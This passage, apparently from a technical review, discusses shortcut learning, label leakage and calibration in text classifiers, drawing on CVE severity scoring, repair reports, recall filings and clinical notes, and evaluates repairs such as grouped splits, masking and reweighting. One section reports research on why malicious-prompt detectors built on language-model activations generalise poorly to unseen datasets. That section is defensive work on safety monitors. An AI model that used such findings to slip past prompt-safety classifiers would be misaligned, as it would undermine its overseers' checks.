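Guo and colleagues tried to predict an entry's missing details from its other details. Their neural network correctly predicted 94% of vulnerability types, 89% of attacker types, 79% of root causes and 70% of attack methods. They tested it by hiding details that the entries contained, so it may do worse on details the writer left out. The product was among the most useful inputs for predicting attacker type, root cause and attack method, so a predicted root cause is partly a guess from the product's history. If someone adds that guess to the entry, a later classifier will use it as if it were a fact about the new flaw.

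### Errors on entries with too little text

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attacker needs special privileges, and a formula converts the ratings to a score from 0 to 10. Dixit and colleagues found that a word-count classifier and their larger, fine-tuned language model both had trouble with the shortest descriptions, so the larger model did not overcome the lack of text. The word-count classifier was 60% accurate on the shortest quarter of descriptions.

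When a description leaves out a limiting condition, the models tend to give the usual rating for that type of weakness. One 2024 entry mentions a "malicious user", and the language model rated the flaw as requiring no privileges and scored it 9.8. NIST scored it 7.2, apparently because the entry also mentions an administrative service. Another entry doesn't mention any action by a user, but NIST rated the flaw as requiring one. The model gave 9.8 to 20% of the test entries, although only 10.5% have that score. Fewer than half of the flaws it rated critical were also rated critical by NIST.

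Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, asked six general-purpose language models to rate over 31,000 entries. They found no strong correlation between accuracy and description length. This may be consistent with Dixit's finding that accuracy levelled off for longer descriptions, because a correlation can easily be weak when length affects accuracy only among the shortest texts.

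OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 79% across the eight metrics, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common rating. Jafarikhah and colleagues also tried adding other fields for 1,000 entries. The product code and the type of weakness made little difference, but the CVE number produced a "large but misleading" gain, because the models used it to recall ratings that were already public. The number contains no information about the flaw, so it would not help with a new flaw that nobody has rated. This is label leakage from the model's memory rather than from the record. Deleting the number may not remove all the leakage, because a model could also remember the description.

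The six models often made the same mistakes. All six were wrong about the effect on availability for 28.7% of entries, and GPT-5 was wrong for 32%. For attack complexity, the reported share that all six got wrong is 17.9%. That can't be right if GPT-5's error rate was 15.3%, because all six can't be wrong more often than one of them is, so the overlap is uncertain. Combining the models raised average accuracy by only one point over GPT-5. Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that better descriptions would help more than better classifiers.

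Inconsistent labels may be another reason. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports entries from the same issuer that have identical descriptions and weakness types but different ratings. In one pair of Microsoft entries, one is rated medium and the other critical, so a classifier given only the description cannot match both ratings.

Issuers also rate vulnerabilities differently from one another. For 194 of 266 issuers, the median entry differs from the National Vulnerability Database's rating on at least one metric. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may learn an issuer's appetite for risk instead of severity, and that accuracy can drop by 40% when a model trained on one source is used on another. Any phrase that identifies the issuer, such as the Linux kernel's opening sentence, can therefore help a model predict a rating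 even if the description contains no information about severity.

### Uninformative commit messages

A commit message is the note that a programmer attaches to a change in the code. The kernel team turns these notes into CVE descriptions, so an uninformative note can leave the description without useful detail. Islam and Zacchiroli (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, graded 50,673 messages about security fixes by searching for six kinds of term: a vulnerability number, a weakness type, a severity, a security word, an action such as "fix" and a word for a flaw such as "bug". None of the messages had all six. On GitHub, 43% were graded "poor" because they had too few kinds of term, and 16% had none. On other code-hosting sites, the figures were 20% and 2%. The share of GitHub messages graded "good" was 9.9% up to August 2022, but fell to 8.2% when later messages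 were included.

These grades are too high for boilerplate. Under the published rules, "Fix bug" is a "medium" message because it contains an action and a flaw, although it gives no details of the problem.

Islam and Zacchiroli also found that messages in the standard Conventional Commits format were less informative than others. Of the messages in that format, 8% were good and 50% poor, compared with 23% and 31% of the rest. But about half of all the messages came from sites other than GitHub, and those messages were better. On GitHub, 8% were good and 43% poor, which is much closer to the figures for the standard format. If most messages in that format come from GitHub, the format may indicate little more than where a message came from, and the comparison doesn't show that using the format makes programmers write worse messages.

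### Several records of the same case

Ihshaish and colleagues measured how much a score depends on the choice of record by changing only the text and keeping the cases, labels and split the same. They retrained each type of classifier on each record. Besides the GE repairs and the recalls, they used 89,194 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others submit accounts of incidents. An analyst writes a short synopsis of each report and labels its main problem. The classifiers predicted whether the main problem was the aircraft, as it was in half of the reports.

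These are the macro-F1 scores of a TF-IDF classifier, a recurrent neural network that reads words in order, and RoBERTa. The recurrent network and RoBERTa scores are averages over three training runs. GE's computing environment doesn't allow pretrained models such as RoBERTa.

| Record | TF-IDF | Recurrent network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE: customer's complaint | 0.362 | 0.327 | – |
| GE: technician's report | 0.776 | 0.783 | – |
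| GE: repair note | 0.891 | 0.910 | – |
| Recalls: defect summary | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Recalls: safety consequence | 0.722 | 0.669 | 0.742 |
| Recalls: remedy | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.723 |
| Safety reports: reporter's narrative | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Safety reports: analyst's synopsis | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.890 |

For the GE repairs, replacing the customer's complaint with the technician's report raised the network's score by 0.456, while the largest gain from changing the model was 0.092. Customers write their complaints before anyone has diagnosed the fault, in about 50 characters on average, so boilerplate can't explain the 0.456 gain. The technician's report contains new information, but it also differs from the complaint in author, length and vocabulary, and the study can't separate these effects.

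Explicit outcome words account for some of the 0.127 gap in score between the technician's report and the repair note, and boilerplate could explain more of it. Masking the outcome words lowered the network's score from 0.910 to 0.872, while a rule that used only those words scored 0.292. The mask removed only a list of words, so a stock sentence that technicians use for one kind of repair could still identify that repair. About a third of the repair notes share their text with another note, and many name the replaced part.

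Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the labels. GE engineers and an academic colleague examined 168 technicians' reports that a classifier had got wrong according to the parts record, and judged that the text supported the classifier's answer in 126 of them. In 61 of those 126, the technician described a faulty part but the shop had issued no part. The reviewers could see the classifier's answer and didn't examine any reports it had got right, so these counts don't give an error rate for the labels.

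### Duplicate text in recall filings

With 39% of consequence texts identical to another campaign's, duplicates might seem to explain the differences between the recall fields. Ihshaish and colleagues had already kept identical texts on the same side of the split, but 1,313 of the 3,325 test campaigns still had a near-duplicate in the training set, meaning a text in the same field with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. They repeated the comparison with near-duplicates grouped, with the words in the class names masked, and with the newest campaigns as the test set. The table gives the TF-IDF scores:

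| Test | Defect summary | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 0.816 | 0.722 | 0.673 |
| Class names masked | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Near-duplicates grouped | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.629 |
| Trained on 2000–2021, tested on 2022–2026 | 0.776 | 0.684 | 0.614 |

The defect summary stayed well ahead each time, so neither copied text nor component names can explain its lead. Near-duplicates may have raised the original scores by a few hundredths, but the grouped split also changed the mix of classes in the test set, which explains part of the drop. Generic sentences link so many campaigns that one group contains 4,418 campaigns from different classes.

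Those generic sentences could be one reason the consequence field scores lower. If filings about brakes and steering both warn only of a higher risk of a crash, a classifier can't tell them apart, just as it can't tell the empty repair reports apart. The consequence field's lead over the remedy field is less secure, because it largely disappeared when the recurrent network used the same word vectors for all three fields.

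### Model rankings that depend on the record

TF-IDF beat the recurrent network on the safety reports' narratives in all three training runs but lost to it on the synopses in all three. The differences are under 0.011, and in each comparison the difference in one run was not statistically significant. The recall data show a similar reversal, with TF-IDF slightly ahead of RoBERTa on the defect summary and 0.05 behind on the remedy. A team that tested the models on only one field could therefore choose the worse model for another field.

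The analyst's habits of wording might explain the network's small gain on the synopses, because the same workflow produces both the synopsis and the label. Masking the words in the category names lowered the synopsis score by only 0.005, so those words alone don't explain the gain, but other stock phrases still might.

A larger difference in these reports comes from missing text. In 1,530 test cases, a second person had also reported the incident. Models trained on the main narratives scored 0.165 to 0.187 lower when given the second account instead. The drop was about 0.55 when that account had fewer than 25 tokens and close to zero when it had more than 150. The completeness of an account seems to matter much more than who wrote it.

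### Which records exist when the decision is made

Ihshaish and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the input. If record v comes into existence at time τᵥ, a test of a decision made at time τ may use only the records in

A(τ) = {v : τᵥ ≤ τ and the system may read v}.

If GE wants to order parts before a unit reaches the shop, it can use only the customer's complaint, and the relevant score is 0.33. The 0.91 is a fair score for coding finished repairs. Similarly, the synopsis can help check an analyst's coding but can't help decide which reports the analyst should read first. The rule also applies to systems that search for their own documents, since a repair note is inadmissible during triage whether the system finds it or a developer supplies it.

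The rule allows the CVE number as input because the number usually exists before the rating does. But in a test on old entries, a language model may have memorised the later ratings and can use the number to recall them, so a developer also has to consider what the model may have memorised.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right for about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

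ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose the classifier that uses the closing sentence has 95% confidence on the 700 informative reports and 80% on the 300 empty ones.

| Reports | Confidence | Accuracy at first | Accuracy once both workshops print the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 informative | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 300 empty | 80% | 80% | 56% |

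At first, the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although it guesses the fault from the workshop in 30% of the reports. Afterwards, its ECE is 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072. This looks modest because it averages a 24-point gap between confidence and accuracy on the empty reports with no gap on the rest.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if words among the three most influential in the text were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcuts by this definition, and the ECE was 0.01 for every model. On a dataset of hateful tweets, the share was about the same, but the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain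 that the shortcuts usually gave the right answer for news and often the wrong one for tweets. A model that relies on shortcuts can therefore have a low ECE when those shortcuts work on the test data.

Their definition of a shortcut is very broad. It includes "awesome" in a favourable review, and they accept that words such as "President" can be genuine clues to world news. They also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results hardly support this. Averaged over the eight datasets, the five models' shortcut shares range from 80% to 84% and their ECEs from 0.17 to 0.21, with no clear relationship between the two.

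Some of the high ECEs are also hard to believe. On film reviews, one model has an F1 of about 95 out of 100 and an ECE of 0.47. With two classes, a model's confidence in its choice is at least 50%, so this model would have to be nearly always right but barely more than 50% sure. Perhaps the calculation used the probability of one fixed class instead of the class the model chose. That mistake would also affect the tweets, which have two classes, but not AG News, which has four.

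Calibration can get much worse when a shortcut stops working. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports tests on HANS, the set of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. For example, "If the unit failed, the shop replaced it" contains the clause "the unit failed" but doesn't imply it. On pairs like this, where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, two models with under a billion parameters were right only 16% to 21% of the time, although one of them had been the most accurate model on ordinary pairs, at 96%. Their expected calibration error (ECE) on HANS rose to about 0.18, while models with at least 3 billion parameters had an ECE of at most 0.087.

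Using a larger model may not help with every shortcut, though. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that spurious correlations in training text lead language models to state false facts with high confidence, that confidence-based detectors miss these errors, and that larger models make them too.

### Confidence thresholds and human review

Organisations often let a classifier handle cases where its confidence is high and send the others to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs c, a review costs r, and the classifier has probability p of being right. A review that always finds the right answer is worthwhile when (1 − p)c > r, which means when p is below 1 − r/c. If sending a unit to the wrong queue costs four times as much as a review, the firm should review every report with a confidence below 75%. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies a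 cost-based threshold to support tickets, and notes that the confidence language models express in words is generally too high.

With the 75% threshold, a classifier that ignores the closing sentence sends all 300 empty reports to a person, because its confidence in them is only 56%. The classifier that uses the sentence sends none. Sending none is the better choice while the sentence's link to the label holds, because the average loss from errors is equivalent to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 reviews per report, compared with one review to check it. Once workshop B adopts the sentence, the average loss rises to 0.44 × 4 = 1.76 reviews per report, or 528 for all 300, but nobody checks the reports because the classifier's confidence is still 80%. Thresholds can also fail when the topic changes, as DistilBERT's did on ISOT.

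Sending a report to a person also does not guarantee a better answer. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a system defers does not show what happens to them afterwards. A reviewer who can inspect the unit may identify the fault, but one who sees only "No fault found" has to guess, and the firm pays for 300 reviews without gaining accuracy. "Can't tell from this record" may then be the correct answer, and *READY or Not* treats such a verdict as a valid result, separate from the decision to involve a person.

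Disagreement between two models can identify cases that need review better than low confidence does. Ihshaish and colleagues compared a model that read the narratives of the safety reports with one that read the synopses. The models disagreed on 11.3% of the test cases, and on those the better model did little better than chance. Reviewing the 11% of cases with the most disagreement would have caught 43% to 45% of the synopsis model's errors, compared with 38% to 39% for the 11% with the lowest confidence. This method works only after an analyst has written the synopsis. Half of the test cases were aircraft problems by design, so the workload would differ in real use.

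Running several models on the same text is a weaker check. Jafarikhah's six language models often gave the same wrong rating, probably in part because they were all given the same incomplete descriptions. Separate records can have the same weakness if they share a source. If workshop A's template put a distinctive sentence in both the technician's report and the repair note, two classifiers could agree on "power supply" because each had recognised the workshop from that sentence.

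## Evaluation designs and repairs, and where each fails

A developer who suspects that a classifier sorts reports by workshop can train a second classifier on only the boilerplate. For the two workshops, this phrase-only baseline is right for 80% of the 1,000 reports, and adding the word "fuse" raises accuracy only to 82.4%. The baseline takes minutes to run and measures how accurate a classifier could be using the boilerplate alone. It doesn't show whether the full classifier uses the boilerplate, because that classifier might reach the same answers from the reports' content.

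### Baselines without the content

Stop words are common words such as "and" and "the", which many developers delete because they seem to carry no information. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on stop words alone, and these classifiers predicted the class significantly better than chance. Classifiers trained on the full text didn't need stop words to do well on data like their training data, but the words could make them perform worse on other data.

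A surface-only baseline replaces the words with a few measurements of the text. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used six: the number of negation words, whether the text opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. The researchers applied logistic regression to these measurements on 15 datasets, one of which was their own cleaned version of another. In TruthfulQA, for example, each question comes with one true and one false answer, and the classifier had to tell them apart without the question. They trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, and did this five times, always keeping both answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set.

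| Dataset | ROC-AUC from six surface features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (correct and made-up answers) | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (the same for medicine) | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.509 |

The made-up answers in HaluEval QA average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so length is enough to identify most of the made-up ones. In HaluBench, another benchmark, 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA, and the six features reach 0.971 on those.

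A low figure rules out only these six cues. SNLI's figure is low, at 0.591, but Gururangan and colleagues had got 67% of the dataset right with a classifier that used the actual words of the hypothesis. A baseline that receives only the answer also can't detect a cue that depends on the combination of question and answer.

A high result also needs interpretation. The result for TruthfulQA drops from 0.715 to 0.592 without the two negation features, but its questions are about popular misconceptions, which correct answers often deny. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation may be appropriate there, and object only that the wording in a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much about which answers are correct.

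### Grouped splits

*Assessment of Natural Language Processing Methods*, a study of notes from a multiple sclerosis clinic in Toronto, uses the simplest form of grouped split. The researchers put 80% of the notes in the training set and 20% in the test set, keeping each patient's notes together in one set. Where doctors copy notes forward, randomly splitting individual notes would test the classifier on paragraphs it had already trained on.

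A random split can separate documents in nearly every group that should stay together. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes 62,899 documents that language models wrote for testing library classification. In a pilot, eight models each wrote a document from each of 600 briefs. Splitting by document put versions of the same brief on both sides for 598 of the briefs, while grouping by brief kept all the versions together. But briefs weren't stored for the earliest two thirds of the final collection, so Bommarito couldn't group those documents or check how many briefs straddle the split.

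Grouping by near-duplicate or by patient removes the advantage of having seen the same text in training. A classifier can still use the closing sentence as a shortcut, because reports from both workshops appear in both the training and test sets. Groups can also become too large to be useful, as when generic sentences linked 4,418 recall campaigns together. A split by date tests only for change over time, and on ISOT it didn't expose the shortcut.

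With only two workshops, grouping by workshop reveals little about the classifier the firm would actually use, which trains on both workshops and can learn the closing sentence as a clue. Suppose the firm trains on workshop A's reports and tests on workshop B's. The closing sentence is in every training report, so the classifier can't learn it as a clue, and it doesn't affect the result. At workshop A, even a report without "fuse" has a 68% chance of being about a power supply, so the classifier labels all of workshop B's reports "power supply" and is right for 20% of them. The accuracy is low because the mix of faults differs between the workshops, even though "fuse" separates the faults equally well at both, with a ROC-AUC of 0.725.

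### Leaving out one dataset at a time

With more sources, a developer can hold out each one in turn and still train on a varied collection. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with a logistic regression that uses a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin gathered 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts and merged two that were nearly the same. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so in those 11, anything that identified the dataset also gave the label. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

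| Test, with Llama-3.1-8B | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Each dataset left out in turn | 0.912 |

With three other language models, the gap between the first and last rows ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The gap also varied widely between datasets. Leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1% in one case, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% in another. The average gap was still 12.5 points on the five datasets with a substantial share of both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it.

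The figure of 0.912 may be too low. A dataset of one class has no ROC-AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the predictions of all 17 classifiers. Many of the comparisons therefore pair a malicious prompt scored by one classifier with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the classifiers use different scales, this lowers the pooled figure even if each classifier ranks prompts well.

The method also doesn't show why a score falls. Leaving out a dataset removes its formatting from the training data, but it may also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, and a classifier can reasonably fail on an attack it wasn't trained on. When Fomin deleted 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, the pooled ROC-AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The test can also be too lenient. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless,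 were exact duplicates across datasets, so some "unseen" datasets overlapped with the training data.

### Masking with a control

A score may fall after masking because the texts are shorter. Bommarito controlled for this by testing two versions of each document, one with its own label terms removed and one with the same number of random words removed. The label terms were the names of the document's subject, topics and genre, along with their plurals and longer component words. The models had to choose one of 21 subjects for each document. The table gives the average macro-F1 of 21 models on SHELF, on passages from the free library Project Gutenberg, and on LCSHBench, a set of real catalogue records.

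| Collection | Full text | Without label terms | Without random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.7978 | 0.7641 | 0.7974 |
| Project Gutenberg | 0.4318 | 0.4203 | 0.4325 |
| LCSHBench | 0.5248 | 0.5012 | 0.5264 |

Masking label terms lowers the score on SHELF by about 3.4 points, while shortening the text barely lowers it. The drops can't be compared between collections, because the mask removed nine words from the average SHELF document and fewer than one from the average catalogue record.

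The control shows that label terms matter more than random words, but using them isn't wrong in itself, since a text about birds ought to contain the word "birds". To judge whether label terms appear too often, Bommarito counted how often the first 200 words of a text include the name of its subject class. They did in 6% of Project Gutenberg texts and 19% of SHELF texts, so the excess in SHELF is probably an artifact of how the models wrote it.

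The mask may also exaggerate the loss. It removed only each document's own terms, so a text on law that mentions education would lose "law" and keep "education", which then points to the wrong class. Masking every class name in every document, as Ihshaish and colleagues did with the recall filings, avoids this.

In SHELF, the leak made little difference to the choice of model. The models' rankings with and without label terms correlated at 0.987.

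### A placeholder can become a clue

Many developers mask a word by replacing it with a fixed marker. If the firm masked the closing sentence this way, every report from workshop A would end in nine markers and none from workshop B would, so the classifier could use the markers exactly as it had used the sentence.

The same thing happened with real records in a study by Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They trained TF-IDF classifiers to choose among 50 diagnosis groups from either the history section of a hospital discharge note or a short case summary that a language model had written from the record. To hide the answer, they masked the names of diagnoses in two ways.

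| Text | Unmasked | Placeholder | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case summary | 0.491 | 0.525 | 0.495 |
| Patient history | 0.559 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

The classifiers were more accurate when placeholders replaced the diagnosis names than when the names were left in, probably because the number and position of the placeholders showed how often and where the writer had named the diagnosis, which differs from one disease to another. The choice hardly affected language models that had no training on the text. Zhu and colleagues recommend masking the names by deleting them.

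But deleting diagnosis names didn't remove the underlying leak either. Four language models chose the right diagnosis for 39.7% of the summaries and for 25.4% of texts limited mostly to what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. After the researchers deleted the names from both, the gap was 14.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 before. The summaries still contained words such as "melena", which means black stools caused by bleeding in the gut. A doctor might have learned of some of these symptoms at the bedside, so the gap is an upper limit on what hindsight contributed.

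### Deleting text and removing records

Deletion is also the most obvious repair. In medicine, it began as a way to handle copied notes. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* showed in 2013 that copying distorts methods that count which words occur together, because quirks in the heavily copied notes of a few patients look like general patterns. In *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of removing duplicate text on four prediction tasks. Removal usually did little harm and sometimes improved the results significantly. They also turned some correct predictions into wrong ones by adding copies of a patient's existing notes, so a hospital that cleans its training notes should clean new notes the same way.

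Later results, including the small changes in F1 after TRACE, point in the same direction. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) split each note into sentences that had appeared in recent notes and sentences that were new, and gave a program both parts as separate inputs. The program learned to choose ventilator settings from past intensive-care records, and its estimated results were better than with unsplit notes. Splitting the notes keeps the old text available, which matters when a repeated symptom is still present. The result is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because choosing a treatment is a different task.

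None of this work aimed to break a link between a phrase and a label. Removing duplicate records would leave all of the workshop reports in place, because each describes a different repair. Deleting the closing sentence raises the classifier's score from 59.0% to 72.5% when each workshop receives an even mix of faults, and the classifier then relies on "fuse". But this works only if the firm knows every mark that identifies workshop A. ISOT had so many identifying marks that deleting 1,000 words barely affected the classifier.

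Another option is to remove whole records until the cue no longer predicts the label. Namjoo and colleagues scored every TruthfulQA question by how strongly its two answers supported the link between the six features and the truth, deleted the highest-scoring question, recalculated, and repeated this until the ROC-AUC was at most 0.53. They then put back any question that didn't push it over that limit. This left 476 of the 790 questions, with a ROC-AUC of 0.528. AFLite, an older method that removes the records a classifier predicts most easily, left a ROC-AUC of 0.603 at the same size.

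To see whether the pruning had helped, they trained nine kinds of classifier on the full and the pruned question sets. On 131 new questions that reversed the cue by giving false answers the surface features of true ones, eight of the nine did better after pruning, five of them significantly. One rose from 27% to 45%, still worse than guessing. On another 131 new questions, written without regard to those features, no classifier changed significantly.

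### Reweighting the groups

Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count for more in training. The developer first divides the records into groups, usually one for each combination of source and label. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, then looks for the classifier whose worst group is as good as possible:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the records i in group g.

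Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, n_g is the number of records in group g, and ℓ is the loss, or penalty, for a record. For logistic regression, the loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Calculate each group's average loss L_g, multiply the group's weight q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η sets the speed, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
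2. Adjust the classifier to reduce Σ q_g L_g.

The classifier that uses the closing sentence and "fuse" has an average loss of 1.26 on workshop A's displays and 1.24 on workshop B's power supplies, the two groups where the sentence suggests the wrong label. Its loss on the other two groups is about 0.2. The two high-loss groups therefore gain weight until the sentence no longer helps the classifier. The weights settle at about 0.26 for each power-supply group and 0.24 for each display group.

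Fixing all four weights at 0.25 produces the same labels and is easier to check by hand. Each report then counts 250/n_g times:

| Group | Reports | Weight of each report | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop A, power supply | 480 | 0.52 | 100% | 50% |
| Workshop A, display | 120 | 2.08 | 0% | 95% |
| Workshop B, power supply | 80 | 3.13 | 50% | 50% |
| Workshop B, display | 320 | 0.78 | 95% | 95% |

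After reweighting, the sentence accompanies 250 power-supply reports and 250 display reports, so its odds ratio is 1 and its weight in the classifier is ln 1 = 0. "Fuse" keeps its weight of 2.94. Accuracy on a random split falls from 82.4% to 69.8%, and a developer who looks only at that figure will reject the repair. With an even mix of faults, however, reweighting raises accuracy by 13.5 points, as much as deleting the sentence does.

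Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 weighted reports give estimates only about as precise as 614 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw². Weighting also fails when a group has no reports. Workshop C has sent no display reports, so no weights can balance "Depot return".

A large network can memorise its training records unless regularisation or early stopping prevents it. It then has almost no loss in any group, so the group weights hardly matter. Deep Feature Reweighting avoids this problem by refitting only the trained network's last layer, on held-out records with equal numbers from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava's best repair for toxic comments was of this type. The method assumes that the network has already learned the content as well as the shortcut. Theoretical work by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggests that this may not be true when exceptions to the shortcut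 are rare.

Reweighting did not improve the detection of malicious prompts. Fomin weighted each prompt by 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the size of its dataset, and performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. This is unsurprising, because these weights make small datasets count for more without balancing the classes inside them, and 11 of the 17 datasets had only one class. Balancing the categories of attack lowered performance by 0.8 points.

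Fomin also tried removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered scores by 1.75 points on average, whereas removing 16 random directions lowered them by 0.02. The score rose 21 points on one dataset and fell 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies the dataset apparently also helps to recognise attacks, so removing it makes them harder to recognise. The best of the seven repairs gained 0.7 points.

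### Adjusting for provenance

A developer who knows the source of each training record can give that information to the classifier openly, then average it out. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, did this with logistic regression. They added the source z to the text x during training. For a new record, they calculated the probability of the label as if the record came from each source in turn, and averaged the results according to each source's share of the training data:

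P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

In the workshop example, a report containing "fuse" has a 98% chance of being about a power supply if it comes from workshop A and a 71% chance if it comes from workshop B. Weighting these by each workshop's share of the reports gives an adjusted probability of 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.87, whichever workshop wrote the report. Without "fuse", the adjusted probability is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.45, which is close to the boundary but sends the report to the display queue. If workshop A had supplied 70% of the reports, this probability would have been 0.51, and every report would have gone to the power-supply queue.

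The closing sentence is still in the text and carries the same information as the source, so training could give the weight to either. Ding and colleagues dealt with this by marking the source with a large number, such as 10, instead of 1. Regularisation then favours the source mark over the boilerplate. Their fix relies on the same preference for large features that Puli and colleagues blamed for shortcuts.

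The method was tested on 4,405 social-history sections from two places, the University of Washington and the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, with drug abuse as the label. In training, half of the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes were positive. The many test sets varied the balance between the two sites but kept the overall share of positive notes the same. This design isolates dependence on the source better than a single new test set does, because changes in average precision can't come from a different share of positives.

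When more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, the reverse of the pattern in training, the adjusted classifier's average precision exceeded the ordinary classifier's by up to 0.04 with word features and up to 0.06 with neural network features. When even more came from Washington than in training, the ordinary classifier's average precision was higher by 0.01 to 0.02, because the shortcut had become more reliable and the adjusted classifier no longer used it.

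Like reweighting, the method requires a known source that contains both labels. A simpler method may work just as well. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing such repairs, reports that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data is still a strong baseline when that correlation changes. The firm could do that by drawing 80 reports from each of the four groups, but it would have to discard the other 680.

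### Collecting data without the link

Where possible, a better repair is to collect records in which the source doesn't predict the label. The firm could assign incoming units to its workshops at random for a few months. Each workshop would then receive the same mix of faults, apart from chance differences, so its template wouldn't predict the fault. Random assignment also works for marks that nobody has noticed. But a hospital can't assign its patients at random, and a developer working with an old archive can't change how its records were collected.

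Bommarito could do this because the documents were synthetic. Subject, genre, audience and other properties were drawn independently, which produced odd combinations such as casual maps about ecology, and several models wrote from every brief. Cramér's V measures the association between two categorical variables, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.016 between writing model and subject in the balanced part of SHELF, compared with 0.59 between workshop and fault for the two workshops.

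Independence at the source didn't prevent a new leak, because the prompts described the subject and genre in other words but gave the topics by name, and the models copied those names into the text. Synthetic records also differ from real ones. A word-count classifier trained on SHELF had a macro-F1 of 0.88 on SHELF and 0.32 on Project Gutenberg. Real collections differ from each other too. A word-count classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on the catalogue records.

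### Whether to delete the phrase or balance the data

Deleting boilerplate doesn't require knowing where each record came from, and it works even when all of a source's records have the same label. Balancing the labels within each source leaves the text intact and also weakens source-specific cues that nobody has listed. The two methods produce the same classifier in the case of workshop A's closing sentence, but different ones when a stock phrase itself indicates the correct label.

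Suppose both workshops write "Output voltage restored" in 90% of their power-supply reports and 5% of their display reports. An overzealous developer might delete this phrase along with the closing sentence, since both recur word for word. The table shows how each repair would affect a classifier that can also use the word "fuse". Accuracy is calculated for an even mix of faults at each workshop.

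| Repair | Weight of closing sentence | Weight of "Output voltage restored" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 5.14 | 92.6% |
| Delete both phrases | – | – | 72.5% |
| Balance each phrase across faults | 0 | 0 | 72.5% |
| Balance each workshop across faults | 0 | 5.14 | 92.6% |

Deleting the stock answer, which helps predict the fault, lowers the classifier's score by 20 points. Leaving in the closing sentence, which is a shortcut, doesn't lower the score here, because the stock answer is a strong enough predictor to outweigh it. Balancing the data can do the same damage as deletion if the developer defines the groups by phrase. The groups have to be defined by workshop, because within each workshop the stock answer still predicts the fault and the closing sentence doesn't.

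Bommarito measured a loss of this kind in real text. Telling the models to avoid the topic names cut the share of documents containing them from 82% to 4% for one model and from 62% to 23% for another, but it also removed some of the content. A judge who didn't know which instruction each document came from found that coverage of the assigned topics fell by 11.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 3.4 to 19.5. Bommarito kept the original prompt.

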